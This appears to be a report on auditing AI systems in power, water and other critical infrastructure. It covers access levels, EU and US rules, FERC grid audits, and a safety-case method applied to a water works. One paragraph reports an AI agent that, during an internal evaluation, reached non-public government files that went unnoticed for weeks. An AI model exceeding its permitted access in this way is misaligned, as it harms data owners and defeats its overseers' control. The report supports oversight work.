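# Independent auditing of AI systems in critical infrastructure: methods, access and the effects of openness

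## What is an independent audit of AI in critical infrastructure?

An independent audit of an AI system is one in which a body that neither built nor runs the system assesses it against stated criteria and reports what it finds. Critical infrastructure means systems whose failure would seriously harm a society, such as power, water, transport, communications and health care. Operators of these systems use AI to forecast demand, spot failing equipment and advise control-room staff, and in some places to operate machinery directly.

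Southern Water, a utility in the south-east of England, has one such system in its sewers. Sewage collects in a pumping station's wet well before the pumps lift it, and for years an alarm sounded whenever the water in the well rose above a fixed level. In heavy rain dozens of alarms went off together, and staff could not tell which ones mattered. Smart Water Magazine's *Turning an alarm flood into actionable alerts* describes the replacement, a cloud service from StormHarvester. A machine-learning model learns each station's normal pattern of pump starts, run times and water levels. It compares live readings with that pattern and with local rainfall, and sends an alert with a likely cause when something looks wrong. It has detected clogged pumps, stuck non-return valves and failing level sensors. It also flagged a pump that was taking longer than usual to empty its well, where the crew found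 a damaged impeller and a mass of rags with a brick in it.

The developer is the firm that trains the model, here StormHarvester. The integrator builds the model into equipment or software, which StormHarvester's engineers did with the utility's staff. The operator, Southern Water, runs the system and sends out the crews. An auditor would be a fourth party with no role in developing, integrating or operating the system. The supply chain can also include more firms. Southern Water's *Artificial Intelligence Avoids Equipment Failure* describes a separate tool from the firm Samotics that comes with its own monitoring hardware for submerged pumps, with up to 3,500 devices planned for 2025.

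About 88% of StormHarvester's alerts lead to a verified problem, according to the magazine's account, which is promotional in tone. This figure reflects the rate of false alarms and would be the same whether the model missed five other faults or five hundred. The article includes no count of missed faults, and the operator would struggle to produce one, since crews mostly inspect places where there was an alert. An auditor would have to search for missed faults, for instance by replaying the readings from before known breakdowns. Storms would deserve particular attention because the model treats high water in heavy rain as normal, so a blockage that starts during a downpour may be the fault it is most likely to miss. The auditor would need to ask whether such conditions fall within the system's operating envelope, the range of conditions in which it is meant to work and for which its evidence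 holds.

### Where AI sits in a plant

Legal lists of critical infrastructure cover more than utilities. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) cites a 2022 EU directive that names 11 sectors, including energy, transport, health, drinking water, wastewater, banking, food and space. The United States lists 16, according to HSToday's *Agentic AI Expands Critical Infrastructure Attack Surface Beyond Governance*.

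Within a plant, engineers separate office computing from operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitor or control physical equipment. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) with other US agencies and partners from six countries. The document sorts AI uses by the Purdue model, a standard layered map of a plant. Sensors and actuators are at level 0, local controllers at level 1, supervisory systems at levels 2 and 3, and business networks at levels 4 and 5. Predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3 and large language models at levels 4 and 5. The table below orders the main uses by how directly an error reaches equipment or a patient, from least to most.

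| Use | Example | What stands between an error and the physical world |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model assistant | Searching maintenance records | A member of staff reads the answer and decides |
| Forecasting | Predicting power demand or outages | Planners turn the forecast into a schedule |
| Anomaly detection | Southern Water's pump alerts | A technician inspects before touching anything |
| Clinical alert | Warning that a patient is getting worse | A nurse or doctor responds, perhaps within minutes |
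| Advice to operators | Recommending a setting in a control room | An operator accepts or rejects it |
| Control | Balancing load on a grid | Fixed safety limits and fallback systems |
| Driving | Steering a vehicle or ship | Fixed limits, and a human supervisor if there is one |

AI agents, programs that carry out a series of actions by themselves, have no fixed row in the table because what they can affect depends on the permissions an operator gives them. CISA advises that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT.

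AI systems in the same industry can belong in very different rows. Rockwell Automation, an industrial-control supplier, has described AI for pumping stations at another English utility, Severn Trent, that would run the stations independently, making room in the network before a storm and diverting water away from overflow points. An error in that system would move water without anyone's approval. Sharma and Pursiainen distinguish systems that a human supervises and can override from those that cannot act until a human approves. They accept full automation for jobs such as millisecond load balancing, where people are too slow, provided the design guarantees that the system stays within safe limits.

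A human check helps less than the table suggests, though. A technician who inspects a pump will catch a false alarm, but if Southern Water's model misses a fault, there is no alert for a technician to check, and there may be no other safeguard.

In *Load-Bearing*, a December 2026 paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky judge that AI is fast becoming integral to the core functions of US critical infrastructure and that adoption is outpacing the ability to guard against the risks. They compare this to the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and exposed themselves to cyber threats that they still struggle with. They want safeguards in place now, before AI is so deeply embedded that reversing course becomes too expensive.

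Trade reporting only partly fits that picture. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, found that power companies were using AI to forecast demand and rank maintenance jobs, but that outputs nobody can audit were holding back wider use. One expert told her that few utilities could work out afterwards which inputs an AI system had used, what it had done and why. The two accounts can both be right if advisory uses are spreading quickly while operators hesitate to give AI control.

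In September 2026, New York moved to require utilities to report on their AI twice a year, according to *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (The News International, 2026). Utilities' uses of AI include facility inspections, outage modelling and customer service (King, 2026, *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI*). The reports could give an auditor a list of systems to start from, but they are not independent audits because each utility reports on itself.

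### What separates an audit from other checks

Internal testing checks many of the same things as an audit, but the people who run it have a stake in the result. StormHarvester and Southern Water tuned the alerts together, and the 88% figure came from that work. CISA recommends that operators carry out regular security audits or obtain proof that the vendor has done so, but a vendor's audit of its own system is still internal testing.

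Red-teaming is deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. A red team might feed the pump model false level readings to see whether it can hide a blockage. A successful attack proves that the model has a weakness, but a failed one proves little, because another team might have tried something else. Certification is a formal statement that a product or organisation meets a standard, often issued before sale or use. An audit can supply the evidence for a certificate, but it can also examine one installation years later, after the operator has replaced half the pumps. Accident investigators start with a known harm and trace its causes, whereas an auditor has to look for failures that have not happened yet.

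The "stated criteria" in the definition matter because the same system can pass under one criterion and fail under another. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) gives the example of COMPAS, a tool that US criminal courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica argued that COMPAS was unfair because its false positive rates differed by race, to the disadvantage of Black defendants. The developer answered that the tool was fair because it was calibrated, meaning that a given score matched the same actual risk across groups. A pump model can likewise raise few false alarms but miss many faults, so the auditor has to decide what counts as passing, and under which conditions, before seeing the results.

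### Kinds of access and kinds of openness

What an auditor can check depends on what the developer and operator let the auditor see. There are four kinds of access:

- Black-box access is the ability to send inputs and see outputs, and nothing more. The auditor submits a set of pump readings and sees whether an alert comes back.
- Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as the probability that the model assigned to a fault.
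- White-box access is full access to the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), its architecture and its activations (the values it computes while processing an input).
- Outside-the-box access covers the material around the model: training data, source code, logs, test results and the staff who can explain them.

An auditor can have the last kind of access along with any of the others. According to Vadlamani and colleagues, internal teams today typically have white-box access, trusted third-party auditors have grey-box access, regulators have one or the other, and outside researchers and users have only black-box access. They count reading a developer's documentation as grey-box access, while the list above counts it as outside-the-box access. Under either classification, independent auditors usually see less than internal teams do.

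Publication is another route to access, but people often confuse the terms for it. Open weights are trained parameters that anyone can download, whether or not the developer also publishes the training code and data. Open source originally meant source code under a licence that lets anyone use, study, change and share it, but people also use the term loosely for AI models with only their weights public. Open data is training, test or operating data that outsiders can obtain and reuse. A pump model could have open weights even if the sewer readings used to develop it were secret.

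### Why a plant is harder to audit than a chatbot

An auditor can send a chatbot ten thousand prompts over a weekend, and a bad answer during the test hurts nobody. But jamming a live pump at a sewage pumping station to see whether the model detects the fault could cause the overflow that the model is meant to prevent, and the station cannot shut for a week of tests because sewage keeps arriving. CISA tells operators to start with equipment set aside for testing, then move to realistic replicas with real controllers attached, and only then try the system in production. Much of an auditor's evidence will therefore come from test equipment and replicas, and the auditor must also judge how closely these match the real plant.

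AI failures can also have more serious consequences in critical infrastructure. Pendleton and colleagues write that a model failure at a bank might cause a needless fraud alert, while the failure of an AI-enabled control system at a utility might cut off power and water. The worst failures are also rare, which leaves few real examples to test against, and CISA lists safety-related edge cases among the data that plants find difficult to capture. Sharma and Pursiainen add that infrastructure failures cascade, often spreading through electricity and communications to other sectors, and that models trained on past data cope poorly with events unlike any in that data. Years of good performance in ordinary conditions are therefore weak evidence of how a system will perform in a rare emergency.

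Many plants rely on old devices without standard data formats or much computing power, so a model that works at one plant may receive different or poorer data at another. A finding about the model in general may therefore not hold for a particular plant.

Finally, the evidence an auditor needs could also help an attacker. CISA warns that network diagrams, asset inventories and control-logic drawings stay useful to attackers for years, and even routine pressure or flow readings can reveal how a site behaves. A model trained on such readings may retain traces of them, so its weights may also be sensitive. Outside-the-box access to a water works would therefore give an auditor much of the information a saboteur would want.

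### A proposal for independent audits

Falco, Shneiderman and colleagues set out one of the fuller designs for such a system in *Governing AI Safety through Independent Audits*. The 20 authors include engineers, lawyers, insurance specialists and a former chairman of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents. They argue that published AI principles are worthy but give little practical help. They want independent auditors to check risk assessments made before use, audit trails kept during use, and compliance with the rules of the jurisdiction and sector. They address systems that act automatically on their own decisions. That would include Severn Trent's self-running stations but not Southern Water's alerts, which a person acts on, though the paper leaves each sector to decide which systems need auditing.

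In the assessment, which comes first, developers and operators list what could go wrong and how they have reduced each risk. They revisit the list as conditions drift away from the training data. According to the paper, mathematical proof of safety suits specific, well-understood features, and methods such as stress tests are used for the rest, where nobody can list all the situations a system might meet.

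They take financial audit as their model for making this routine. They say the US adopted common accounting principles in 1973, the securities regulator made listed companies follow them within 18 months, and investors now trust audited accounts except where there is fraud, as at Enron. They want AI auditors to work the same way, using rules that a system either meets or does not. They concede that nobody has yet written the equivalent "building code" for highly automated systems, and this is where the comparison is weakest, because accountants had agreed principles to audit against. CISA reported a similar gap in 2025, finding that international technical standards for AI mostly suit office computing rather than operational technology (OT).

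The paper models AI audit trails on aviation's flight recorders, which capture what an aircraft did and under what conditions. Investigators combine that record with witness accounts and physical evidence. An equivalent for AI would let them study near misses as well as accidents. The paper also proposes that companies publish the data in anonymous form, which goes further than aviation does. What a recorder should store varies by industry. A medical device, for example, would log sensor data and the time of every keypress. For the pump model, a useful record would hold the readings, the rainfall data, the model version, the alert and what the crew found. It would also have to cover the hours when the model raised no alert, because a missed blockage, unlike a plane crash, may go unnoticed. Wilden's expert suggests that most utilities are some way from keeping such a record. The paper cautions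 that a recorder is of limited use without trained investigators and an agency that people trust.

Adherence is the most local part of the scheme. The paper proposes a national oversight board for each sector, with regional committees where rules differ. It accepts the drawbacks of having many regulators because it expects small specialist ones to be more agile. Insurers, courts and government agencies would give audits force. An insurer, for example, could refuse to cover a company without risk assessments and continuous logs. Insurers would also want the logs to help settle who pays after an accident, such as a crash involving a self-driving car whose sensors go out of line after a garage repairs a flat tyre. The same dispute could arise among the developers, integrators and operators of a pump model. At first, the paper would prefer governments to reward audits, through tax breaks for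 instance, rather than compel them, because regulators are still learning where the risks lie. It also acknowledges that the framework needs testing and refinement on systems in active use.

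## Who audits these systems now, and what does the law require?

Neither the EU nor the US government yet requires an independent audit of the AI that helps run a power grid or a water supply. Both mostly leave the checking to the firms that build and operate the systems. Outside examiners look at AI in products that needed approval long before they contained AI, such as medical devices and aircraft. Federal auditors who check the security of the US grid have also begun to find AI tools there.

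### The EU's rules for power and water

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. The strictest requirements apply to high-risk systems, which include safety components used to manage road traffic and critical digital infrastructure, or to supply water, gas, heating and electricity. Before such a system goes on sale or into use, its provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a procedure for showing that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, logging, human oversight and accuracy. The provider is usually the developer, but an integrator that sells the system under its own name also counts as a provider.

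Under paragraph 2 of the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers of AI for critical infrastructure use "internal control", a procedure that does not involve a notified body (a third party that an EU state designates to assess products). Nobody outside the company has to examine the model before a utility starts using it. The provider checks its own quality management system against the AI Act, examines its own technical documentation, and confirms that its design process and its plan for monitoring the system after sale match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE mark.

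Article 43 treats biometric systems, such as face recognition, more strictly. Their providers may use internal control only if they have fully applied the official technical standards, and otherwise must go to a notified body. The Commission can extend outside assessment to critical infrastructure without a new act of parliament, but it must first consider how well internal control has worked and whether notified bodies have the capacity. It will have little evidence on the first question until the rules have been in force for some time. The EU amended Article 43 in 2026, but none of the main changes described in Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, would bring notified bodies into the procedure for critical infrastructure.

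The amendments delayed the duties for critical infrastructure and the other listed high-risk uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Duties for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws will start on 2 August 2028. Orrick attributes the delay partly to difficulty producing technical standards. A system already on the market before December 2027 is exempt unless someone substantially modifies it afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private utility that installs a model in November 2027 could therefore run it for years without even the provider's own assessment under the Act.

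The EU also narrowed the definition of a safety component. According to Orrick, the system must now be intended to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, and AI used only for performance, efficiency or convenience does not count. A system whose failure would endanger people still counts. Southern Water's pump alerts would be a hard case if a utility in the EU used them. The provider could call them a maintenance aid and point out that the Act refers to the supply of water, not the removal of sewage. A critic could answer that a missed blockage can send sewage into homes. The provider makes the first judgement about whether the rules apply, and if it decides they do, it also judges whether the system passes.

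### What EU authorities can demand to see

National market surveillance authorities, the regulators that police products already on sale, have much stronger rights to information than an outside auditor would. Article 74 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, entitles them to a high-risk system's documentation and the data used to train, validate and test it, where their work requires it. They can also obtain the source code, but only if they need it to judge whether the system complies and have already tried testing and checks based on the data and documentation and found them insufficient.

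Authorities start with outside-the-box access and get access to the code last. An independent auditor hired by a utility has none of these rights and sees only what the contract allows. Outsiders may also struggle to learn which systems exist, because providers register high-risk AI for critical infrastructure in national registers rather than in the EU's main database.

The 2026 amendments gave the Commission's AI Office exclusive supervision of AI systems when the same company develops both the system and the general-purpose model it is built on. If a large AI developer sold a control-room assistant based on its own model, the AI Office could supervise it. Orrick reports that the amendments also clarify the office's powers to inspect remotely and on site. These powers let officials investigate but do not establish scheduled audits.

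### Products that already need outside approval

A hospital's AI can face much closer examination than a water company's. Under EU medical device law, makers of software that informs diagnosis or treatment generally need a certificate from a notified body before selling it. Article 43(3) of the AI Act adds the Act's requirements to that assessment, so the same body can check both.

It also lets the notified body obtain the training and test data, ask the provider for more evidence, and run its own tests if the provider's are unsatisfactory. If all other reasonable means fail, the body can ask for the trained model, including its parameters. Software that warns nurses when a patient is deteriorating can therefore get a third-party examination before sale, while software that protects a city's electricity supply gets an internal one. The difference has more to do with legal history than with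 how many people a failure could hurt, because medical devices already had notified bodies and the EU built on them.

Some product laws also let a manufacturer skip outside assessment if it has applied all the relevant technical standards. Article 43 keeps that option, but only if the manufacturer has also applied standards or common specifications covering the AI requirements. The 2026 amendments moved machinery into a separate group of products with fewer obligations under the Act. Orrick adds that the Commission can limit how far the Act applies where a sector's own law has equivalent AI rules. Even a thorough assessment of a medical device covers the product as sold, so a hospital with different patients or older monitors would still need evidence about its own installation.

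Aircraft belong to the same group as machinery, so the aviation regulator decides most of the detail. In November 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, and took comments into February 2026. The specifications build on EASA guidance from 2024, which sorts AI by how much it does without a person, from assisting a pilot to acting alone. The guidance calls for "learning assurance", which means evidence that the training data represent the conditions in which the system will operate and that the trained model performs as intended there. EASA already certifies aircraft designs, so it can examine this evidence as part of an approval the manufacturer already needs. Water companies in the EU have no comparable approval for their AI.

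### US guidance for infrastructure operators

In the United States, a 2023 executive order required the agencies responsible for each critical infrastructure sector to assess AI risks and report to the Department of Homeland Security. In December 2024 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the results. All the assessments identified uses of AI, but none fully measured the level of risk by combining the likelihood of harm with its severity. Without that, the agencies could not properly match safeguards to risks. GAO recommended better guidance, and the department agreed. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025.

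The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards body, began a different effort in April 2026. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) announced a critical infrastructure profile, a version of NIST's voluntary AI risk framework adapted to these sectors. The profile is meant to guide operators in managing risks and help them tell developers and suppliers what they need from a system. The examples include control systems that fail safely, diagnostic assistants that leave an auditable explanation for each recommendation, and plant-monitoring AI that someone watches for conditions "outside verified regions of validity". Those regions are close to what this report calls an operating envelope.

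NIST's *Concept Note*, the project's web page, does not require an independent audit. It could still give auditors criteria, since it promises common definitions across sectors and support for rigorous testing. The work was at an early stage in April, when the note invited operators and suppliers to join a group that would give feedback while NIST developed the profile.

### Audits of the US power grid

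Independent audits are already routine on the US grid, though AI is not their main subject. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves mandatory reliability standards for the high-voltage network, including critical infrastructure protection (CIP) standards against cyber and physical attack. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) enforces the standards under FERC's oversight, and FERC can also enforce them directly, according to FERC's *2025 Lessons Learned from Commission-Led CIP Reliability Audits* (2025).

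FERC staff published the lessons from their latest audits on 13 October 2026. They had examined several companies over the preceding fiscal year, remotely and on site, with staff from NERC and its regional bodies. *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings*, an account by the security consultancy Ampyx Cyber, reports that most of what the companies had in place met the mandatory requirements. The auditors also found AI tools increasingly embedded in the regulated environments. Companies generally controlled the tools' access, but in different ways.

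The relevant rules govern access to the grid's control systems and to sensitive information about them. FERC's report created no new standard for AI. The AI tools FERC gave as examples were ChatGPT, Google Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot, according to Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Control and NERC CIP*. An auditor applying these rules would ask whether Copilot could open a confidential network diagram and who had approved that access. The auditor could still pass a utility whose demand-forecasting model was badly wrong every cold morning, because access rules do not cover forecast accuracy.

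The audits are independent and use stated criteria, but the individual audits are not public, so outsiders learn little about any one company. The audits also leave out local distribution, the lower-voltage lines that bring power to homes, because federal law excludes it from these standards.

### New York's inventory of utility AI

State regulators can regulate those local networks, and New York's Public Service Commission has started by asking utilities what AI they use. Its order of 17 September 2026 covers 12 electric, gas and water utilities, including Con Edison and National Grid. Ampyx Cyber's *New York Utility AI Inventory Order* explains that each utility had to make two filings by 16 November unless it obtained an extension. The first is an inventory of every use of AI, describing the system, its purpose and the level of human oversight. The second sets out the utility's policies,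 including how it tests AI before use, verifies it and lets staff override it. The commission's chair said that reports would come twice a year, but the order requires only these two filings.

The commission defined AI broadly, as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people set. This seems to cover old statistical forecasting software as well as chatbots, so utilities must also say which kind of model they use, as The News International reported. The broad definition helps auditors because a utility cannot leave out an influential forecasting tool just because its staff don't call it AI.

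Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*, a collection of trade reporting, calls the inquiry an audit in a headline. The inquiry is closer to an audit than the earlier reports about a filing requirement suggested. The commission is independent of the utilities and plans to judge their procedures against "commonly accepted AI Governance frameworks", which leaves the exact criteria open. But the commission would review the utilities' written descriptions of their procedures, and a utility could describe an excellent method for testing its outage model and still have a poor model. Dennis DiBari, the state official who presented the order, called it "step zero".

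Arizona has moved more slowly. One of its utility commissioners opened an inquiry into similar questions in March 2026, and the state scheduled a workshop with four utilities for October. The inquiry requests information, whereas New York's order compels named companies to answer.

### Commitments by developers of general-purpose models

Separate commitments apply to the companies that train general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. These commitments matter to a utility that uses such a model, but they don't apply to its plant.

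The most prominent is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, developers of the most advanced models should set up four layers of control:

- Controls inside the company monitor a model's abilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
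- An internal team checks that these controls work.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses them as well.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

The accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as industry self-regulation with a vague reference to possible future laws. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start".

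The accord also does not specify what would make an assessor independent. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it does not define who is qualified or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could hire the firm that designed its controls, agree on a narrow scope and publish a favourable report. Desai's company sells AI assessments and would probably gain from stricter rules, but she is right about the gap. Payment and accreditation of auditors raise the same problem in every sector and are covered later in this report.

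A water company would learn little about its own plant from even a rigorous assessment under the accord. The assessment would cover the developer's safeguards against dangerous uses and unintended hacking, but not whether an assistant built on the model reads a pump's maintenance history correctly.

The US government also tests some models itself. In May 2026 NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before and after release, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Developers may supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, which lets evaluators see what a model can do when it does not refuse. This is outside evaluation, but it focuses on national security.

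An executive order issued the next month encourages developers to give the government and certain infrastructure operators access to advanced models 30 days before release, down from 90 in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Developers do not have to agree, but an operator that gets access could try a model on its own tasks, or look for ways that attackers might use it, before the public has it.

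### Should independent audits be mandatory?

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US agency that advises the president on technology policy, collected arguments for and against mandatory evaluation in *Required Evaluations* (2024). The agency favoured requiring independent evaluation where the risk warrants it, as a check on false claims and dangerous systems.

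Supporters of a mandate mostly based their case on companies' incentives. The trade union federation AFL-CIO considered voluntary evaluation insufficient. Protofect, another commenter, said companies had few reasons to pay for an external audit unless the law or their customers demanded one. Farley, also a commenter, warned that the market would probably reward lax audits, if it had any effect at all. If Farley is right, a mandate would also need rules to protect auditors' independence, or companies would buy the easiest audit that satisfied the law.

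Opponents answered that auditors did not yet have adequate standards to audit against. An association of human-resources employers said there were no mature, accepted standards for judging bias in AI, and that audits could be burdensome and threaten intellectual property. The Business Roundtable, which represents chief executives, wanted industry to assess itself. OpenAI considered voluntary commitments sufficient on issues such as testing before release. BSA, a software trade group, took a middle position and proposed that governments require internal impact assessments instead of independent audits. The EU's internal control for critical infrastructure is similar in that the law requires an assessment but the provider carries it out.

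Commenters also disagreed about cost. The US Chamber of Commerce estimated hundreds of thousands of dollars per audit, while the Certification Working Group called audit costs modest compared with the cost of developing the system. Both could be right, depending on the company. A developer selling one model to fifty utilities could spread the cost of auditing it, but a small water company would struggle to pay for an audit of its own installation. NTIA suggested several ways to reduce costs, such as building on internal checks and letting auditors ask specific questions without obtaining all the underlying data.

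These comments predate most of the incidents and rules described above, and they mostly concern AI in general. FERC's 2026 audits provide evidence from working infrastructure, although the problems they found did not involve AI. One lesson concerned a parent company or shared contractor that controlled generation for several operators from a single control centre. Each operator had rated its own systems as low impact, but together they met the criteria for medium impact, which brings stricter security rules. None of the operators' reviews had accounted for the total. A similar gap could arise if many utilities relied on one AI supplier, since each would assess only its own share of the risk. An auditor who looked at a single utility could also miss the gap, so an audit would need to cover the supplier or the whole group.

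In another case, a company ran new power generation above the regulatory threshold for more than a year before it registered with NERC. The company and others had misunderstood when the duty to register began, so good faith would not have prevented the mistake. Self-assessment is weakest against errors like this, because the people who misread a rule also check whether they have followed it.

An incident at OpenAI also weakens the case for relying on developers alone. According to Ampyx Cyber, one of the company's agents gained access to non-public files on an Australian government health-statistics site during an internal evaluation in June 2026, and OpenAI did not learn of it for about eight weeks. An outside auditor without access to the agent's logs might not have noticed any sooner.

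The best argument of those who oppose mandatory audits is still the lack of standards, and the grid audits support it in one respect. FERC's auditors could identify a late registration because a written threshold set when registration was due. They had no threshold for how many faults a pump model may miss or how inaccurate a demand forecast may be. If governments required audits of these systems now, auditors would have to agree on criteria with each operator or limit themselves to checking access rights and paperwork, for which rules already exist. The case for a mandate is therefore strongest where a regulator can first specify what a system must do, as EASA is attempting for aircraft.

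## How is such an audit carried out, from scoping to re-audit?

An auditor first decides which claim to test and the conditions in which it should hold, then maps the system and its suppliers and lists the hazards. For each hazard, the auditor identifies what should prevent it, which may be the model, the equipment around it or a person. That determines what evidence to gather. Before reporting, the auditor checks for gaps in the argument that the evidence supports. Earlier steps often have to be repeated, because a test can expose a hazard that nobody had listed.

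A drinking-water plant, for example, might use a model to monitor sensors for chlorine, cloudiness, flow and pressure. The model warns the control room when the water may be contaminated, and it can stop a supply pump without human approval.

### Fixing the claim and mapping the system

The claim "The model reliably detects contamination" is too vague to audit. A usable claim specifies the contaminants and concentrations, the time limit for the warning, and which sensors must be working and at what flow rates. These conditions make up the operating envelope. If the waterworks draws from a river, the auditor should ask early whether the claim covers the days after heavy rain.

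A claim about an AI system can miss the main danger, as in a fictional example from the December 2025 guidance by CISA and its partners. An operator wants AI to predict the failure of an industrial generator 30 days ahead. Success means 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and a 10% gain in equipment effectiveness. The only risk listed is that staff might replace equipment too early. An auditor would add the risk that the generator fails without warning. The example includes "reliable predictive failure detection" as a requirement but sets no figure for it, so the system could reach all three targets in a year when it missed the worst failure.

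The guidance has four principles: understand AI, consider whether the plant needs it, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and ways to fail safely. It is voluntary and written for operators, so an auditor can draw criteria from it but cannot treat departing from it as breaking the law.

CISA's guidance is most useful to an auditor for mapping the system. It asks operators to list every AI component and everything that relies on one. Some industrial devices now have AI built in, so the operator's own list may be incomplete. Operators should therefore ask each vendor for a software bill of materials, a list of the components inside a product, and find out where any model runs and whether it needs a constant internet connection. An auditor can compare the vendor's answers with records of the plant's network traffic and report any undeclared connection to a vendor's cloud service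 as a finding in its own right.

### Safety cases and the AMLAS method

Many safety engineers organise their evidence as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The argument divides a broad claim into narrower ones until each rests on something an auditor can inspect, such as a test result. It records the assumptions behind each step. The auditor can then check whether the evidence is sound and whether, if sound, it would be enough to establish the claim.

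Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, set out a way to build such a case for a machine-learning component. They developed it at the University of York. AMLAS has six stages, which run alongside development:

1. **Scope.** Engineers take the safety requirements for the whole system and decide which of them the model must meet. A separate protective device may reduce the burden on the model, and so may a person who checks its output.
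2. **Requirements.** They turn each safety requirement into something measurable. For a car, "identify pedestrians near the crossing" might become locating a person to within five pixels and detecting people with an accuracy of at least 0.93, across a defined range of lighting.
3. **Data.** They specify what data the model needs, collect it and check it for relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance.
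4. **Learning.** Developers train candidate models, test them and record the reasons for their main choices.
5. **Verification.** People sufficiently independent of the developers check the chosen model against every requirement, using tests, mathematical proof or both.
6. **Deployment.** Engineers install the model in the real system, test it in realistic scenarios and monitor whether the assumptions behind it still hold.

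At the data stage, an auditor has some of the most concrete things to check. Hawkins and colleagues describe a model that recognises 43 types of road sign at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and with eight degrees of obstruction, which makes 16,856 combinations. Few developers could collect examples of them all, but AMLAS requires them to identify the gaps and explain why these are acceptable. In another example, 93.6% of the training data for a DeepMind model that detects acute kidney failure came from men, so the model could score well overall but perform poorly for women.

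Developers also have to keep three sets of data apart. They train the model on the first and test it themselves on the second. The third is for verification. The people who collect it look for realistic conditions that might break the model, and they hide it from the developers, who could otherwise fix the particular examples without fixing the general weakness.

AMLAS assumes that even a verified model will make mistakes, so engineers must predict its likely errors and design the rest of the system to tolerate them. They can also run the model in shadow mode, in which it processes live data while an existing system stays in control. This would suit the water works, where an auditor could compare the model's proposed pump stops with what actually happened, without putting the supply at risk.

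*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies the method to an emergency-braking system that detects pedestrians and counts 34 pieces of safety evidence that the process produces. An auditor can use these as a checklist, although a complete set of documents could still contain weak evidence.

AMLAS covers only the machine-learning component and takes the safety requirements for the whole system as given. If the water company never considered a slow leak of solvent into its source, the safety case could appear complete and still omit that danger. The method also focuses on models that learn from labelled examples before use. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) extends it to models that learn by trial and reward, which suit control tasks such as running pumps.

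### Four hazards at a water works

*A missed contamination event.* The model must detect stated contaminants at stated concentrations in time for staff to act. The auditor would replay the sensor records from any past contamination events and add simulated events to ordinary recordings from different seasons. Someone other than the developer should design the simulations. The auditor should also ask a chemist which contaminants would leave all the sensor readings unchanged, because no model could detect those from the readings. The independent safeguards are scheduled laboratory samples and simple alarms that sound when chlorine or cloudiness crosses a fixed limit, regardless of the model's output. Laboratory results take time, so they limit how long people drink contaminated water but do not prevent the first exposure.

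A false alarm that stops a pump can contaminate the water supply, because a loss of pressure can draw dirty groundwater into leaking pipes. CISA wants operators to know how many false alarms to expect compared with true ones. If the model checks the pump once a minute, it makes about 526,000 checks a year, and a false alarm rate of one in 10,000 would stop the pump about once a week. Auditors need a count of false stops during a long period in shadow mode and a test of what happens to pressure when the pump stops. A standby pump that starts automatically would limit the harm, and so would enough stored water to maintain supply while staff investigate. The requirement here applies mainly to the equipment around the model.

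*A failed sensor.* A chlorine sensor that sticks at its last normal reading is more dangerous than one that stops sending data, because its readings still look normal. On a test rig, the auditor would take each sensor in turn, freeze its signal, make it drift or cut it off, and record whether the system detected the fault. Calibration records would show how long a real fault might last before a technician found it. CISA recommends training staff to check AI output against other sensors, and setting thresholds at which the plant returns to non-AI control. That fallback must not depend on the failed sensor. The safeguard is a second sensor, preferably of a different type, connected to an alarm that bypasses the model.

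After months of correct warnings, staff may stop checking the model and treat the absence of a warning as proof that the water is safe. CISA warns that they can also lose the skills to run equipment by hand. Interviews are weak evidence here because few operators will say that they no longer check. Logs that show operators accepting every recommendation are also ambiguous, because the model may have been right. The auditor could instead plant errors in a control-room simulator and count how many the staff catch, including on night shifts. The safeguard has to work without the operator's attention, as an automatic shut-off at a fixed chlorine limit does, so a confirmation button for the same operator would add little.

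The last hazard can also undermine the rest of the safety case. Under AMLAS, engineers may set a lower requirement for the model because a person checks its output. If the person stops checking, the lower requirement is no longer justified, even though the model has not changed.

### Where functional-safety standards fit

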